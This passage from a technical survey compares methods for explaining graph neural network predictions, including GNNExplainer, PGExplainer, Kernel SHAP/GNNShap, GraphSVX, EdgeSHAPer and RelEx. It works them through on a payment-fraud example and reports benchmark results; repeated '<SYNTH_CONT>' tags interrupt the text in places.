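−log p(c) + α · Σ ω(e) + β · H(ω)

where p(c) is the probability of class c on the weighted graph. The α term penalises large explanations. H is the average over edges of −[ω log ω + (1 − ω) log(1 − ω)], an entropy that is highest at a half and zero at 0 and 1, so the β term discourages undecided weights.

*GNNExplainer* used α = 0.005 and 100 to 300 rounds per explanation. Each round takes a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs gradients through the network. In *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), GNNExplainer took 2,340 seconds on the citation network CiteSeer with a GCN. Splitting the graph into 16 clusters cut this to 148 to 211 seconds.

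In the first round on the running example, every weight is a half, so the logit is −0.5 + 0.5·(1 + 1) − 0.5 = 0 and the probability p of "risky" is 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to each edge's weight is −(1 − p) times the edge's effect on the logit, plus α. The entropy term contributes nothing yet because its slope is zero at a half.

| Edge | Effect on the logit | Slope of the loss | Weight moves |
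|---|---|---|---|
| A→T | 2 | −0.995 | up |
| C→A | 1 | −0.495 | up |
| B→T | −1 | 0.505 | down |
| an edge with no effect | 0 | 0.005 | down |

In later rounds, the entropy term pushes each weight further in the direction it was already moving. A→T and C→A end up near 1, and B→T ends up near 0. The size penalty also slowly lowers the weight of a payment that has no effect to 0, so B→T and that payment look the same in the finished mask.

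The masked graph also has a logit of 2.5, or a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.82 on the real graph. The mask keeps the edges that make the prediction most certain, which are not necessarily the edges that reproduce the original prediction.

Edges that support the class can get low weights too. If the network gives the class a probability of 99.9% on the masked graph, an edge with an effect of 2 on the logit lowers the loss at a rate of only 0.002. This is less than the size penalty of 0.005, so the edge's weight starts to fall.

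### When the mask only follows the sign of the gradient

He and colleagues prove that this behaviour is not limited to small examples. Their simplest case is a one-layer network that sums its messages and has no nonlinear step, so the logit is a sum of contributions, one per incoming edge. Since −log p(c) falls as the logit rises, the best subgraph has the largest sum and therefore contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. In this network, the edge gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients all return the contributions themselves, while GNNExplainer returns only whether each one is positive.

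Their result for deeper networks concerns masks with one weight per edge of the input graph. The best weight for an edge is 1 if the slope of the logit with respect to that weight is positive for every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the slope is negative throughout. The running example meets this condition because B→T's slope is always −1, A→T's slope is at least 1, and C→A's slope is positive as long as A→T has a weight above 0.

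The theorem assumes two classes, leaves out the penalties and applies to one edge at a time. It does not cover the case where the optimiser changes many weights together and an edge's slope changes sign during the process. The experiments help show how often this matters.

### Experiments on the sign of the gradient

He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a simple rule they call Positive Gradients, which scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional.

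The first test, Negative Evidence, used graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and it made no errors on the test graph. GNNExplainer matched Positive Gradients almost exactly, with an average similarity of 0.9979.

To recover the negative evidence in the same test, He and colleagues ran GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target, so that it kept the edges it had previously dropped. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave scores with a similarity of 0.9741 to the raw gradients. In the running example, this would give 1 for A→T, 1 for C→A and −1 for B→T. The signs are right, but the sizes (3, 2 and −1) are lost, so the user gets less information from two optimisations than from one backward pass.

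The next test used a four-layer nonlinear network to predict how many steps separated a node from the nearest infected node in a random graph of 1,000 nodes. The network again made no errors on the test graph. The cosine similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients fell to 0.8472. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because scores that are never negative tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. For example, a mask that keeps every edge has a similarity of 0.71 to one that keeps half of them.

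On eight real datasets, He and colleagues trained GCNs, graph attention networks and GINs with one to five layers. Five of the datasets were for node classification: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and the website networks Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. For one node in Cora with a two-layer GCN, the similarity was 0.9570. They also lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges on the node datasets, with slightly more changes in the more nonlinear networks, and for almost all edges on the three graph-classification datasets.

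These results support the theorem for node classification, the relevant case for flagged accounts. But the models for the three website datasets were poor classifiers, with accuracies between 24% and 65%, so the results on the citation datasets deserve more weight.

The theorem may also help explain Di Mauro and colleagues' finding that GNNExplainer's rankings vary widely between random starts. If the optimiser pushes many weights close to 1, the order among them depends largely on where they started and when the optimiser stopped. A user can still read such a mask as a set of edges, but its ranking may be unreliable.

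### PGExplainer's mask generator

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every node. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed training one small neural network to produce the masks for all nodes. Their method, PGExplainer, scores an edge from i to j, when explaining node v, as

s(i,j) = MLP[ h(i), h(j), h(v) ]

where the h's are the vectors that the GNN computed for the three nodes, and MLP is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. The same MLP serves every edge and every target node.

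During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random edge weight:

ω(i,j) = σ( [log ε − log(1 − ε) + s(i,j)] / τ )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and ε is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. The formula imitates switching edges on and off at random but stays smooth enough for gradient descent. For each training node, the method draws several weighted graphs, runs the GNN on them, compares the results with the original prediction and adjusts the MLP. Size and entropy penalties apply here too. The user therefore needs the GNN's internal node vectors as well as its gradients.

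As published, PGExplainer compares the full set of class probabilities, whereas GNNExplainer's loss above uses the probability of only one class. In the running example, the probabilities match best when the masked graph also gives 82%. Keeping all three edges achieves this, so B→T need not disappear. But a size penalty favours reaching 82% with less total weight, by giving A→T a weight of 1, C→A a weight of 0.5 and B→T a weight of 0. The logit is then −0.5 + 1·(1 + 1) = 1.5, the same as on the real graph. B→T again gets the same score as an irrelevant edge, and C→A loses half its weight only to make up for B→T's absence.

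In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on graphs with planted shapes. The table reports AUC, the chance that a random edge from the planted shape scores higher than a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The first three columns of results are for a GNN designed for these tests, and the last two are for an ordinary GCN.

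| Dataset | Gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |

PGExplainer did best in seven of its eight comparisons with GNNExplainer. But AUC measures plausibility and can establish little about faithfulness, as the change of network shows. On Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer's AUC dropped from 0.948 to 0.540 with the GCN, although the GCN still classified 94% of the test nodes correctly. Either GNNExplainer failed to find the edges that the GCN used, or the GCN used edges outside the planted shapes, and the AUC cannot show which.

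The gain in speed is clearer. On BA-Shapes, a trained PGExplainer needed 11 milliseconds per explanation, and GNNExplainer needed 651. Including training, PGExplainer took 4.6 seconds, so it is slower than GNNExplainer for a single node but faster from about the eighth node on. However, PGExplainer can only use what the three node vectors contain, so two edges with identical vectors at their ends must get the same score, even if their actual effects differ.

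### Pruning edges step by step

Pruning removes the least important edge, recomputes the effect of every remaining edge, and repeats. In the running example, it removes B→T first, because doing so doesn't lower the "risky" logit. On the remaining graph, removing C→A lowers the logit by 2 and removing A→T lowers it by 3, so pruning removes C→A next and A→T last.

Recomputing the effects after each removal solves the problem of interchangeable edges. If two payers send T the same maximum, one edge can be removed without loss, but the other then becomes essential and stays. Trying every remaining edge at every step takes about n²/2 runs, or 465 for 30 edges.

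A simple pruner of this kind may remove an edge that looks useless now but would have mattered later. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose a whole sequence of removals. It also measures each removal on a group of similar graphs, made by randomly adding and deleting edges in the original. The reward is higher when a removal changes the prediction little on average, when its effect varies little across the group, and when the remaining graph still gets the right class.

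CastX then applies a statistical test to each edge. It computes the difference between the average output over the group with the edge and without it, then shuffles the individual outputs between the two sets many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large, and CastX keeps the edge if the p-value is below 0.1. In one molecule, CastX removed four edges in succession, with p-values of 0.62, 0.78, 0.50 and 0.12. The next candidate, a bond between oxygen and nitrogen, had a p-value of 0.076, so the pruning stopped.

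Yu and colleagues tested CastX on molecules, Reddit discussions and image scene graphs. Their main measure was how often the predicted class stayed the same when they kept only the top 10%, 20% and so on of the edges, averaged over these fractions.

| Method | Molecules | Reddit | Scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| PGExplainer | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| CastX without the group of similar graphs | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
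| CastX | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

CastX keeps most of its lead over the two mask methods without the group of similar graphs, which adds only 0.02 to 0.03. The comparison did not include gradients, occlusion or simple pruning, so it can't show whether the reinforcement learning was worthwhile. All three tasks also involve classifying whole graphs, not nodes.

The p-values also need careful reading. With a threshold of 0.1, about three of 30 irrelevant edges would pass by chance. Tiny effects pass more easily when the group of similar graphs is larger, and the user chooses the size of that group. The test also concerns an edge's average effect across altered graphs, whereas an investigator asking about T usually wants to know the edge's effect in the payments that actually took place.

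### When a direct score is enough

The methods differ in the access they need, in their cost, and in whether their scores have a sign.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for n edges | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | gradients | one forward and one backward pass | yes |
| Occlusion | outputs | n + 1 runs | yes |
| Simple pruning | outputs | about n²/2 runs | no, gives an order |
| GNNExplainer | gradients | 100 to 300 forward and backward passes | no |
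| PGExplainer | gradients and node vectors | training once, then one GNN run and one MLP pass per edge | no |

Occlusion gives the exact score T would have had without one particular payment, and a surrogate can at best reproduce that score. Like a surrogate, occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so limited access to the model is not in itself a reason to fit a surrogate for this question. To screen many accounts quickly, gradients are a sensible start if they are available, and occlusion can then check the edges they rank highest.

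Questions about several payments together need more care. One extra run, with all edges removed, shows whether the occlusion scores add up to the total effect. In the running example they add up to 4 instead of 2, which reveals a joint effect. A match would suggest that there are no joint effects but not prove it, since joint effects of opposite sign can cancel. If only a few payments are in doubt, one can remove them in every combination, which takes eight runs for three payments but over a billion for thirty. If there are too many combinations to run and the user lacks the gradients that integrated gradients requires, it is reasonable to fit a surrogate to a sample of the combinations.

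## Fitting a linear surrogate to masked copies of the neighbourhood

When there are too many combinations of edges to try, Kernel SHAP runs the network on a sample of them, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses each edge's coefficient as its score. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in 2017 for machine-learning models in general, and GNNShap applies it to graph edges.

### From masks to coefficients

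Kernel SHAP follows the recipe for a local surrogate from the first section: draw many masks, run the network on each masked copy, and minimise the weighted squared error between f(m) and g(m). For a target node with n edges in its computation graph, the surrogate is the linear model

g(m) = φ₀ + φ₁m₁ + … + φₙmₙ

where mᵢ is 1 if edge i is on and 0 if it is off. The coefficient φᵢ is the score of edge i.

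The coefficients can be positive or negative, and φ₀ is the surrogate's output when every edge is off. Like occlusion, the procedure needs only the network's outputs. GNNShap removes the masked edges from the graph before running the network, so its scores describe structural deletion.

The weights w(m) determine what the coefficients mean. With one particular choice of weights, the coefficients are Shapley values.

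### The kernel weights

The Shapley value of edge e averages its effect over all orders in which the edges could be added:

φ(e) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [f(S with e) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of edges that leaves out e, and s is the number of edges in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the edges in which exactly the edges in S come before e.

Kernel SHAP gives a mask that keeps s edges the weight

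w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n,s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n,s) is the number of masks of that size. The table shows some of these weights for 30 edges.

| Edges kept | Number of masks | Weight of one mask | Total weight of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or 29) | 30 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| 2 (or 28) | 435 | 0.0012 | 0.52 |
| 3 (or 27) | 4,060 | 0.000088 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 155,117,520 | 0.0000000008 | 0.13 |

Very small and very large masks get the most weight because they isolate single edges best. A mask with only one edge shows what that edge does alone, and a mask with one edge missing gives the missing edge's occlusion score. The 15-edge masks together still have about an eighth of the total weight of the single-edge masks.

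The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full mask. Kernel SHAP treats their weights as infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on both masks. So φ₀ must equal f(all off), and the n scores must add up to f(all on) − f(all off).

### Why the coefficients are Shapley values

Duval and Malliaros (2021) prove the link in *GraphSVX* by inverting the matrix in the least-squares solution. One can also prove it by comparing two edges, i and j.

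At the best fit, moving a little of the score from j to i cannot reduce the error. Such a move leaves the total unchanged, and it does not affect the surrogate's output on masks that contain both edges or neither. Only masks with exactly one of the two matter. These come in pairs: for every set R of other edges, there is one mask with R and i, and one with R and j. The surrogate's outputs on such a pair differ by φ(i) − φ(j). Setting the derivative of the error to zero therefore gives

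[φ(i) − φ(j)] · Σ w(r + 1) = Σ w(r + 1) · [f(R with i) − f(R with j)]

where both sums run over all sets R, and r is the size of R. The masks of each size contribute exactly 1/n to the sum on the left, and there are n − 1 sizes, so that sum is (n − 1)/n. Dividing by it gives

φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ [r!(n − r − 2)!/(n − 1)!] · [f(R with i) − f(R with j)]

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression, so the difference between any two edges' coefficients equals the difference between their Shapley values. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, because Shapley values always add up to f(all on) − f(all off). Each edge's coefficient therefore equals its Shapley value.

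The proof assumes that the fit uses every mask. With a sample of masks, the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values.

### The running example by hand

With three edges, R is either empty or contains the one remaining edge, and each case has weight 1/2. The logits come from the table of all eight cases in the first section.

- A→T against C→A: with B→T absent, the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1. With B→T present, they are −0.5 and −1.5, again a difference of 1. A→T therefore scores 1 more than C→A.
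- A→T against B→T: with C→A absent, the logits are 0.5 and −1.5, a difference of 2. With C→A present, they are 2.5 and −1.5, a difference of 4. A→T therefore scores 3 more than B→T.

The three scores must add up to 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. If A→T scores x, then x + (x − 1) + (x − 3) = 2, so x = 2. The scores are 2 for A→T, 1 for C→A and −1 for B→T.

Integrated gradients gave the same numbers. The two methods agree whenever the output is linear in each switch when the others are held fixed, but they can differ in networks with nonlinear steps.

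The forced end masks are easy to overlook because the other masks are enough to produce a plausible answer. With three edges, for example, all six masks between the two ends have the same weight, so one can fit the surrogate to them by ordinary least squares.

| What the fit must match exactly | A→T | C→A | B→T | Sum | Surrogate's logit, no payments | Surrogate's logit, all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
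| both end masks | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| only the empty mask | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| neither | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1.17 | 0.83 |

If only the empty mask is forced, every score is 0.4 too low, and the surrogate gives the real graph a logit of 0.3 instead of 1.5. With neither mask forced, the surrogate misses the network's output by 0.67 on both the empty and full masks. Its scores are still right, but only because no joint effect in this example needs more than two edges. If the logit instead rose by 3 only when all three payments were present, the six masks between empty and full would all have the same logit. The unforced fit would then give every edge a score of 0, although each has a Shapley value of 1.

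One way to force the fit is to give the two end masks a very large weight, as Duval and Malliaros do. Another is to replace one coefficient by the required total minus the others. The solution that Akkas prints for GNNShap is

φ = (MᵀWM)⁻¹MᵀWŷ

where M has one row per mask, W holds the weights and ŷ the network's outputs. This formula has no intercept, and the sampling rule covers only masks with 1 to n − 1 edges. Applied literally to the six middle masks, it gives 1.3, 0.3 and −1.7. Anyone who programs the method from the formula should therefore add both conditions.

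### GNNShap step by step

GNNShap first prunes the edges whose messages cannot reach the target. This removed between 59% of the edges (on CiteSeer) and 87% (on a graph of Facebook pages). The Facebook graph went from an average of 7,374 edges per explanation to 948. (In a GCN, a dropped edge may still count towards the degree of a node that sends messages, so the pruned copy gives the original prediction only if the network keeps the old degrees.)

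GNNShap then draws masks of each size s in proportion to that size's total weight, (n − 1)/[s(n − s)]. For 30 edges and 25,000 masks, this rule allots about 3,260 masks to size 1, but only 30 such masks exist, so GNNShap includes all 30 and passes the surplus on to other sizes. Size 15 initially gets about 420 of its 155 million possible masks. Each mask's weight is the total weight of its size divided by the number of masks drawn at that size.

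For every mask it draws, GNNShap also adds the opposite mask, with the zeros and ones swapped. It allows duplicate masks because checking for them took time and brought no clear gain in fidelity.

GNNShap then runs the network on the masked copies in batches. It combines many copies into one large graph, with no links between them, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle them all at once. For 100 explanations on Cora, with 10,000 masks each, batching cut the time from 519 seconds to 7. The gain was smaller on Coauthor-Physics, a network of physicists linked by joint papers, where batching made the runs 12 times as fast, because the larger computation graphs fill the GPU's memory sooner.

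Finally, GNNShap solves for the coefficients by inverting a matrix with one row and one column per edge. Because the matrix grows with the number of edges, GNNShap instead trains the linear model step by step when there are more than 5,000 edges.

### GraphSVX scores nodes and features

Duval and Malliaros use the same kind of weighted fit in GraphSVX, but their masks instead switch on and off the nodes around the target and the target's own features. GraphSVX switches off a node by cutting all its links, and a feature by replacing its value with the average over the dataset.

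Cutting off a node can also disconnect the nodes behind it. If a mask keeps C but not A, then C can no longer reach T. GraphSVX therefore restores a shortest path from C to T and gives the nodes on that path neutral features. (The main text of the paper fills them with average values, but the pseudocode uses the target's own features.)

This repair can change the ranking. Without it, the Shapley values of the three accounts in the running example are 2 for A, 1 for C and −1 for B. With the repair, and a neutral value of 0 for A's feature, C raises the logit by 2 even when A is switched off. The scores are then 1 for A and 2 for C. C now ranks first because the method measures what C's feature contributes when the path is always present. An investigator who doubts a particular payment needs the edge version.

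GraphSVX also samples differently, spending 90% of its budget on the smallest and largest masks. It starts with masks that have one element on or one element off, and moves to the next size only when it has used every mask of the current size. The other 10% goes to random masks in which each element is on with probability one half. With a limited budget and many neighbours, GraphSVX may hardly sample the middle sizes.

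To test GraphSVX, Duval and Malliaros added noisy features and nodes to the Cora and PubMed citation networks, trained new models on them and explained 50 predictions. Almost none of the noise appeared among the top-ranked features and nodes. The test assumes that the models did not use the noise. The evidence that they did not use the noisy nodes is that the graph attention network gave these nodes an average attention of 0.11, not much lower than the 0.15 it gave ordinary ones.

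### EdgeSHAPer averages without fitting

Estimating Shapley values does not require a surrogate. For each edge, EdgeSHAPer draws many random partial graphs, runs the network on each one with and without the edge, and averages the differences in output.

In the running example, the effect of A→T is 3 if C→A is already present and 1 otherwise. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so the average approaches 2. After 100 draws, the typical error is 0.1. B→T always has an effect of −1, so one draw is enough.

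Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2022), in *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions*, recommend 100 draws per edge for molecules, based on an analysis of how the estimates converge. Explaining a molecule took 1 to 1.5 minutes on a laptop with a GPU. The method samples each edge separately, so the scores may not add up exactly to the required total. The user can therefore set a permitted deviation. The software can explain log-odds instead of probabilities. Mastropietro and colleagues warn that the sizes of the scores vary slightly between random seeds.

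Each draw takes two runs of the network and helps to score only one edge. At 100 draws per edge, scoring 30 edges takes 6,000 runs, and scoring the 858 edges of an average Facebook explanation takes over 170,000. In a linear fit, every run helps to estimate all the coefficients, so the surrogate becomes more attractive as the number of edges grows.

For small graphs, EdgeSHAPer is simpler and avoids the errors that fitting a regression can introduce. Chemists use it partly because it separates bonds that support a prediction from bonds that oppose it. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* identifies this as EdgeSHAPer's key difference from GNNExplainer.

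### What the 2024 experiment found

Akkas tested GNNShap in 2024 on six graphs: three citation networks, two co-author networks and the Facebook pages. For each graph, he trained a two-layer GCN and explained the predictions for the first 100 test nodes, leaving out nodes with fewer than two edges. GNNShap used 10,000 masks per node. The table gives the total time for all the explanations and fidelity+, which here is the average absolute change in the predicted class's probability after removing the ten top-ranked edges.

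| Graph | Average edges per node explained | Fidelity+, GNNExplainer | Fidelity+, GraphSVX | Fidelity+, GNNShap | Seconds, GraphSVX | Seconds, GNNShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 159 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 0.206 | 908 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 25 | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 260 | 4 |
| PubMed | 245 | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 1,282 | 5 |
| Coauthor-CS | 162 | 0.053 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1,669 | 19 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 429 | 0.023 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 4,057 | 46 |
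| Facebook pages | 858 | 0.033 | 0.120 | 0.175 | 3,382 | 15 |

GNNShap had a higher fidelity+ than GraphSVX on every graph except PubMed and was about 70 to 245 times as fast. GNNExplainer took about 95 seconds on each graph. GNNShap also did best when Akkas removed the 30% of edges with the lowest scores. On Cora, removing them changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.009, compared with 0.021 for the best method of another kind.

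The comparison with GraphSVX is uneven, because GraphSVX had only 1,000 masks and its node scores had to be converted to edge scores. Akkas therefore also ran GNNShap with GraphSVX's sampling rule and 10,000 edge masks. For the top ten edges on Cora, this version's fidelity+ was 0.200, nearly as good as GNNShap's 0.206. But removing the lowest-ranked 30% of edges changed the probability by 0.062, compared with 0.009 for GNNShap. Sampling masks of all sizes therefore seems to help more with recognising unimportant edges than with finding the most important ones.

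GNNShap's lead over GNNExplainer is harder to interpret, because GNNShap learns from the effects of removing edges from the graph and the test also removes edges. Di Mauro and colleagues showed that such a match can itself raise measured fidelity. GNNExplainer did not have this advantage, because its usual mask scales messages after normalisation.

The experiment also left out the strongest alternatives that need little computation. Its gradient baseline used gradients with respect to node features, not edges, and it did not include occlusion or integrated gradients. We therefore can't tell from these results how much a linear surrogate improves on the direct edge scores of the previous section.

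GNNShap does not bound how far its estimates may be from the true Shapley values, which Akkas acknowledges as a limitation. He reports that this caused no visible problems in the experiments, but fidelity is an indirect check, because a method can pick the right ten edges and still be wrong about their scores.

### How many masks are enough

A linear model with n coefficients needs at least n suitably different masks, and many more if the network has strong joint effects. On the six graphs above, 10,000 masks worked about as well as 50,000. On Cora, for example, Fidelity+ was 0.206 with both.

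Larger neighbourhoods need more masks. Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad (2026), in *Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values*, spread the same method over many GPUs and increased the number of masks until fidelity+ stopped improving. This took around 60,000 masks on Coauthor-CS, with at least 1,000 edges per explanation, and about 600,000 on larger graphs, with 50,000 to 100,000 edges per explanation. The ratio of masks to edges is therefore not fixed: it was at least 18 on Coauthor-CS and 6 to 12 on the larger graphs.

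The larger fits also need a different solver. Akkas and colleagues use an iterative method that never builds the full edge-by-edge matrix. With 128 GPUs, they explained 50 nodes of a Reddit graph in 171 seconds, while GNNShap on one GPU ran out of memory. Running the network took up most of the time.

Once fidelity+ plateaus, more masks no longer improve the choice of top edges, but the individual edge scores may still be unstable. For a single flagged account, repeating the fit with another random seed is a simple way to check this. If the scores of the payments in question change noticeably, more masks are needed.

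### Ranking by sign or by size

Shapley values can be positive or negative, so edges can be ranked by absolute value or by signed value. Akkas uses absolute value, so an edge that counts strongly against the prediction ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. In the running example, C→A and B→T tie for second place under this ranking, while a signed ranking puts C→A second and B→T last.

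The choice between a signed and an absolute ranking affects fidelity+. Removing A→T alone lowers the logit by 3. Removing both A→T and B→T lowers it by only 2, because the two effects partly cancel. An absolute ranking can therefore look worse on this test even if every score is correct. A signed ranking is the natural choice for explaining why T was flagged, with the strongest opposing payments listed separately. An absolute ranking is useful for questions such as which payment records an investigator should verify first.

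The sign of an edge's score also matters when shrinking the graph. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) gives an example from Cora in which the edge with the largest score works against the prediction. A method with unsigned scores would keep this edge as important, although removing it improves the prediction.

To prune the whole graph, the paper uses GNNShap to explain every node's predicted class. It then averages each edge's signed scores over all the nodes the edge affects, removes the edges with the lowest averages, and runs the network without retraining it. On Cora, removing 80% of the edges lowered test accuracy by less than two percentage points with both a GCN and a graph attention network, and cut the GCN's message-passing computation by 64%. With the attention network, removing 80% of the edges from PubMed and 55% from Coauthor-CS did not reduce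 accuracy. On CiteSeer with a GCN, unusually, all the explainers performed about equally well.

The paper attributes part of this success to the signs. However, integrated gradients can also be negative and did not do as well, so the signs alone probably don't explain it.

High accuracy after pruning is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may appear. The scores refer to the predicted class, so removing edges with negative scores tends to make the network more certain of its existing predictions, including the wrong ones. Averaging can also hide large effects of opposite sign. If a payment raises one account's risk score by 2 and lowers another's by 2, its average effect is 0, and pruning would remove it as unimportant.

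### The cost of additivity

Even with every mask and both ends forced, a linear surrogate can be wrong about particular graphs. In the running example, the surrogate is

g = −0.5 + 2·gAT + gCA − gBT

The table compares it with the network.

| Payments present | Network's logit | Surrogate's logit |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A→T | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C→A | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B→T | −1.5 | −1.5 |
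| A→T, C→A | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A→T, B→T | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C→A, B→T | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| all three | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The surrogate is exact in four cases and 1 point too high in the other four, where only one of the edges A→T and C→A is present. Suppose an investigator asks whether T would still have been flagged if C had not paid A. The surrogate gives a logit of 0.5, which means "risky", but the network gives −0.5, which means "not risky". More masks would not correct this, because the fit already uses all eight.

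The score of 1 for C→A is still a correct Shapley value, because it is an average over orders, and in half of them C→A arrives before A→T and adds nothing. But removing C→A from the real graph lowers the logit by 2. A claim about what would have happened without a certain payment should therefore come from running the network once on the graph with that payment removed.

To capture the joint effect, the surrogate can include products of switches. Here, adding a gAT·gCA term makes the surrogate exact, with a coefficient of 2 on that term, 1 on A→T and 0 on C→A. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 3 for three edges to 435 for 30 and over 12,000 for the 159 edges of an average Cora explanation. Including only pairs that lie on a common path to the target would reduce the number but miss joint effects between separate payers.

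Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, score groups of edges instead. Their motivating example is the nitro group in chemistry, whose bonds lose their meaning if one scores them separately. The method, SeeExplainer, has no surrogate:

1. Choose the √n nodes with the most links as centres, where n is now the number of nodes, and assign every other node to a centre by searching outwards.
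2. Try to split each group in two. Accept the split if the two parts' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole group.
3. Remove each group from the graph as a unit, and each link between groups separately, and record the fall in the output.
4. Keep the groups and links whose effect is larger than the average effect of removing a single edge.

The grouping depends only on the graph, not on the neural network, so it can separate edges that act together. The running example has four accounts, so the method picks two centres, A and T, which have two links each. C joins A, and B joins T. The method then scores A→T and C→A separately, because A→T links the two groups while C→A lies within one.

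Chen and colleagues define a joint effect as one where a group of edges contributes more than the edges do separately. When scores come from removals, edges that can replace each other fit this definition, such as two equal payments to a T that takes the maximum. Edges that depend on each other have a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, removing C→A and A→T together lowers the logit by 3, while their separate effects add up to 5. A user should therefore look for differences in both directions. SeeExplainer is designed for classifying whole graphs, so applying it to a single account would need a rule for the group that contains the target.

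*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) also fits a surrogate, but one that can represent joint effects. Instead of one coefficient per player, it fits a network of small tables, one per node, in which two tables share a dimension if an edge connects their nodes in the input graph. Larger shared dimensions can improve accuracy but require more computation. Once the surrogate is fitted, its Shapley values and interaction scores can be calculated exactly, without further sampling, but they describe the graph neural network only as well as the surrogate fits it. The players are nodes, so in the running example the method could report a joint effect of accounts A and C, but not of the payments C→A and A→T.

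## Fitting a richer surrogate around one node: RelEx and PGM-Explainer

A linear surrogate gives each edge a single coefficient, so it can only average out effects that need several edges at once. A surrogate that is itself a GNN can represent such effects. Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh (2020), in *RelEx*, fit one around a single target node, using only the outputs of the model they want to explain. Their method has four steps:

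1. Sample connected subgraphs of the target's computation graph, working outwards from the target.
2. Run the black box on each subgraph and record its output for the target.
3. Train a small GCN to reproduce these outputs.
4. Search for a sparse edge mask that makes the small GCN give the predicted class.

### Sampling outwards from the target

RelEx grows each sample outward, starting from the target. Each edge that touches the part already selected has a fixed probability q of being added. Edges with no path to the target are never sampled, so RelEx wastes no runs on them.

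In the running example, C→A can enter a sample only after A→T has. With q = 1/2, A→T and B→T each appear in half of the samples, but C→A appears in only a quarter. An edge three steps out on a single path would appear in one sample in eight. Zhang and colleagues intend this bias towards nearby edges, but it leaves the surrogate with the least evidence about the payments furthest back.

The value of q also determines how local the surrogate is. If 30 accounts pay T directly, a typical sample with q = 1/2 is missing 15 of the payments, while one with q = 0.9 is missing three. A surrogate can fit the samples with q = 1/2 well and still be wrong about graphs close to the real one.

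Connected sampling also changes what a surrogate has to learn. In every sampled version of the running example, C→A is present only if A→T is too, so the product gAT·gCA always equals gCA. On these graphs the logit is exactly

z = −0.5 + gAT + 2·gCA − gBT

and a linear surrogate fits perfectly, with scores of 1 for A→T, 2 for C→A and −1 for B→T. Kernel SHAP gave 2, 1 and −1 for the same network, because its masks include graphs where C→A is present without A→T. On the graph with only C→A, the new linear model gives a logit of 1.5, while the network gives −0.5. A GCN surrogate avoids this particular mistake, since C's number cannot reach T in it either.

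A GNN surrogate is most useful for joint effects between separate branches. For example, if T takes the maximum of its payers' numbers and two payers both send a 3, either payment alone has the same effect as both together. Connected sampling includes all four combinations of keeping or removing the two payments, and no linear model can fit all four.

### Two objectives and two kinds of mask

Ideally, RelEx would look for the mask M that minimises

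L(Y, f(M)) + Ψ(M)

where f is the black box, Y the predicted class, L a loss such as −log p(c), and Ψ a penalty on large masks. But there are usually too many masks to try them all, and the black box provides no gradients to guide the search. RelEx therefore replaces f with the surrogate g and minimises

L(Y, g(M)) + Ψ(M)

The surrogate must be differentiable, because gradient descent depends on how a small change in each edge's mask value alters the output. The user sees only the mask, so the surrogate doesn't have to be readable, and Zhang and colleagues can use a GCN with residual connections, which pass the output of every layer straight to the end of the network. The drawback, as Kakkad and colleagues point out, is that RelEx has a more complex surrogate than other methods of its kind and needs a second explanation method to produce an explanation from it.

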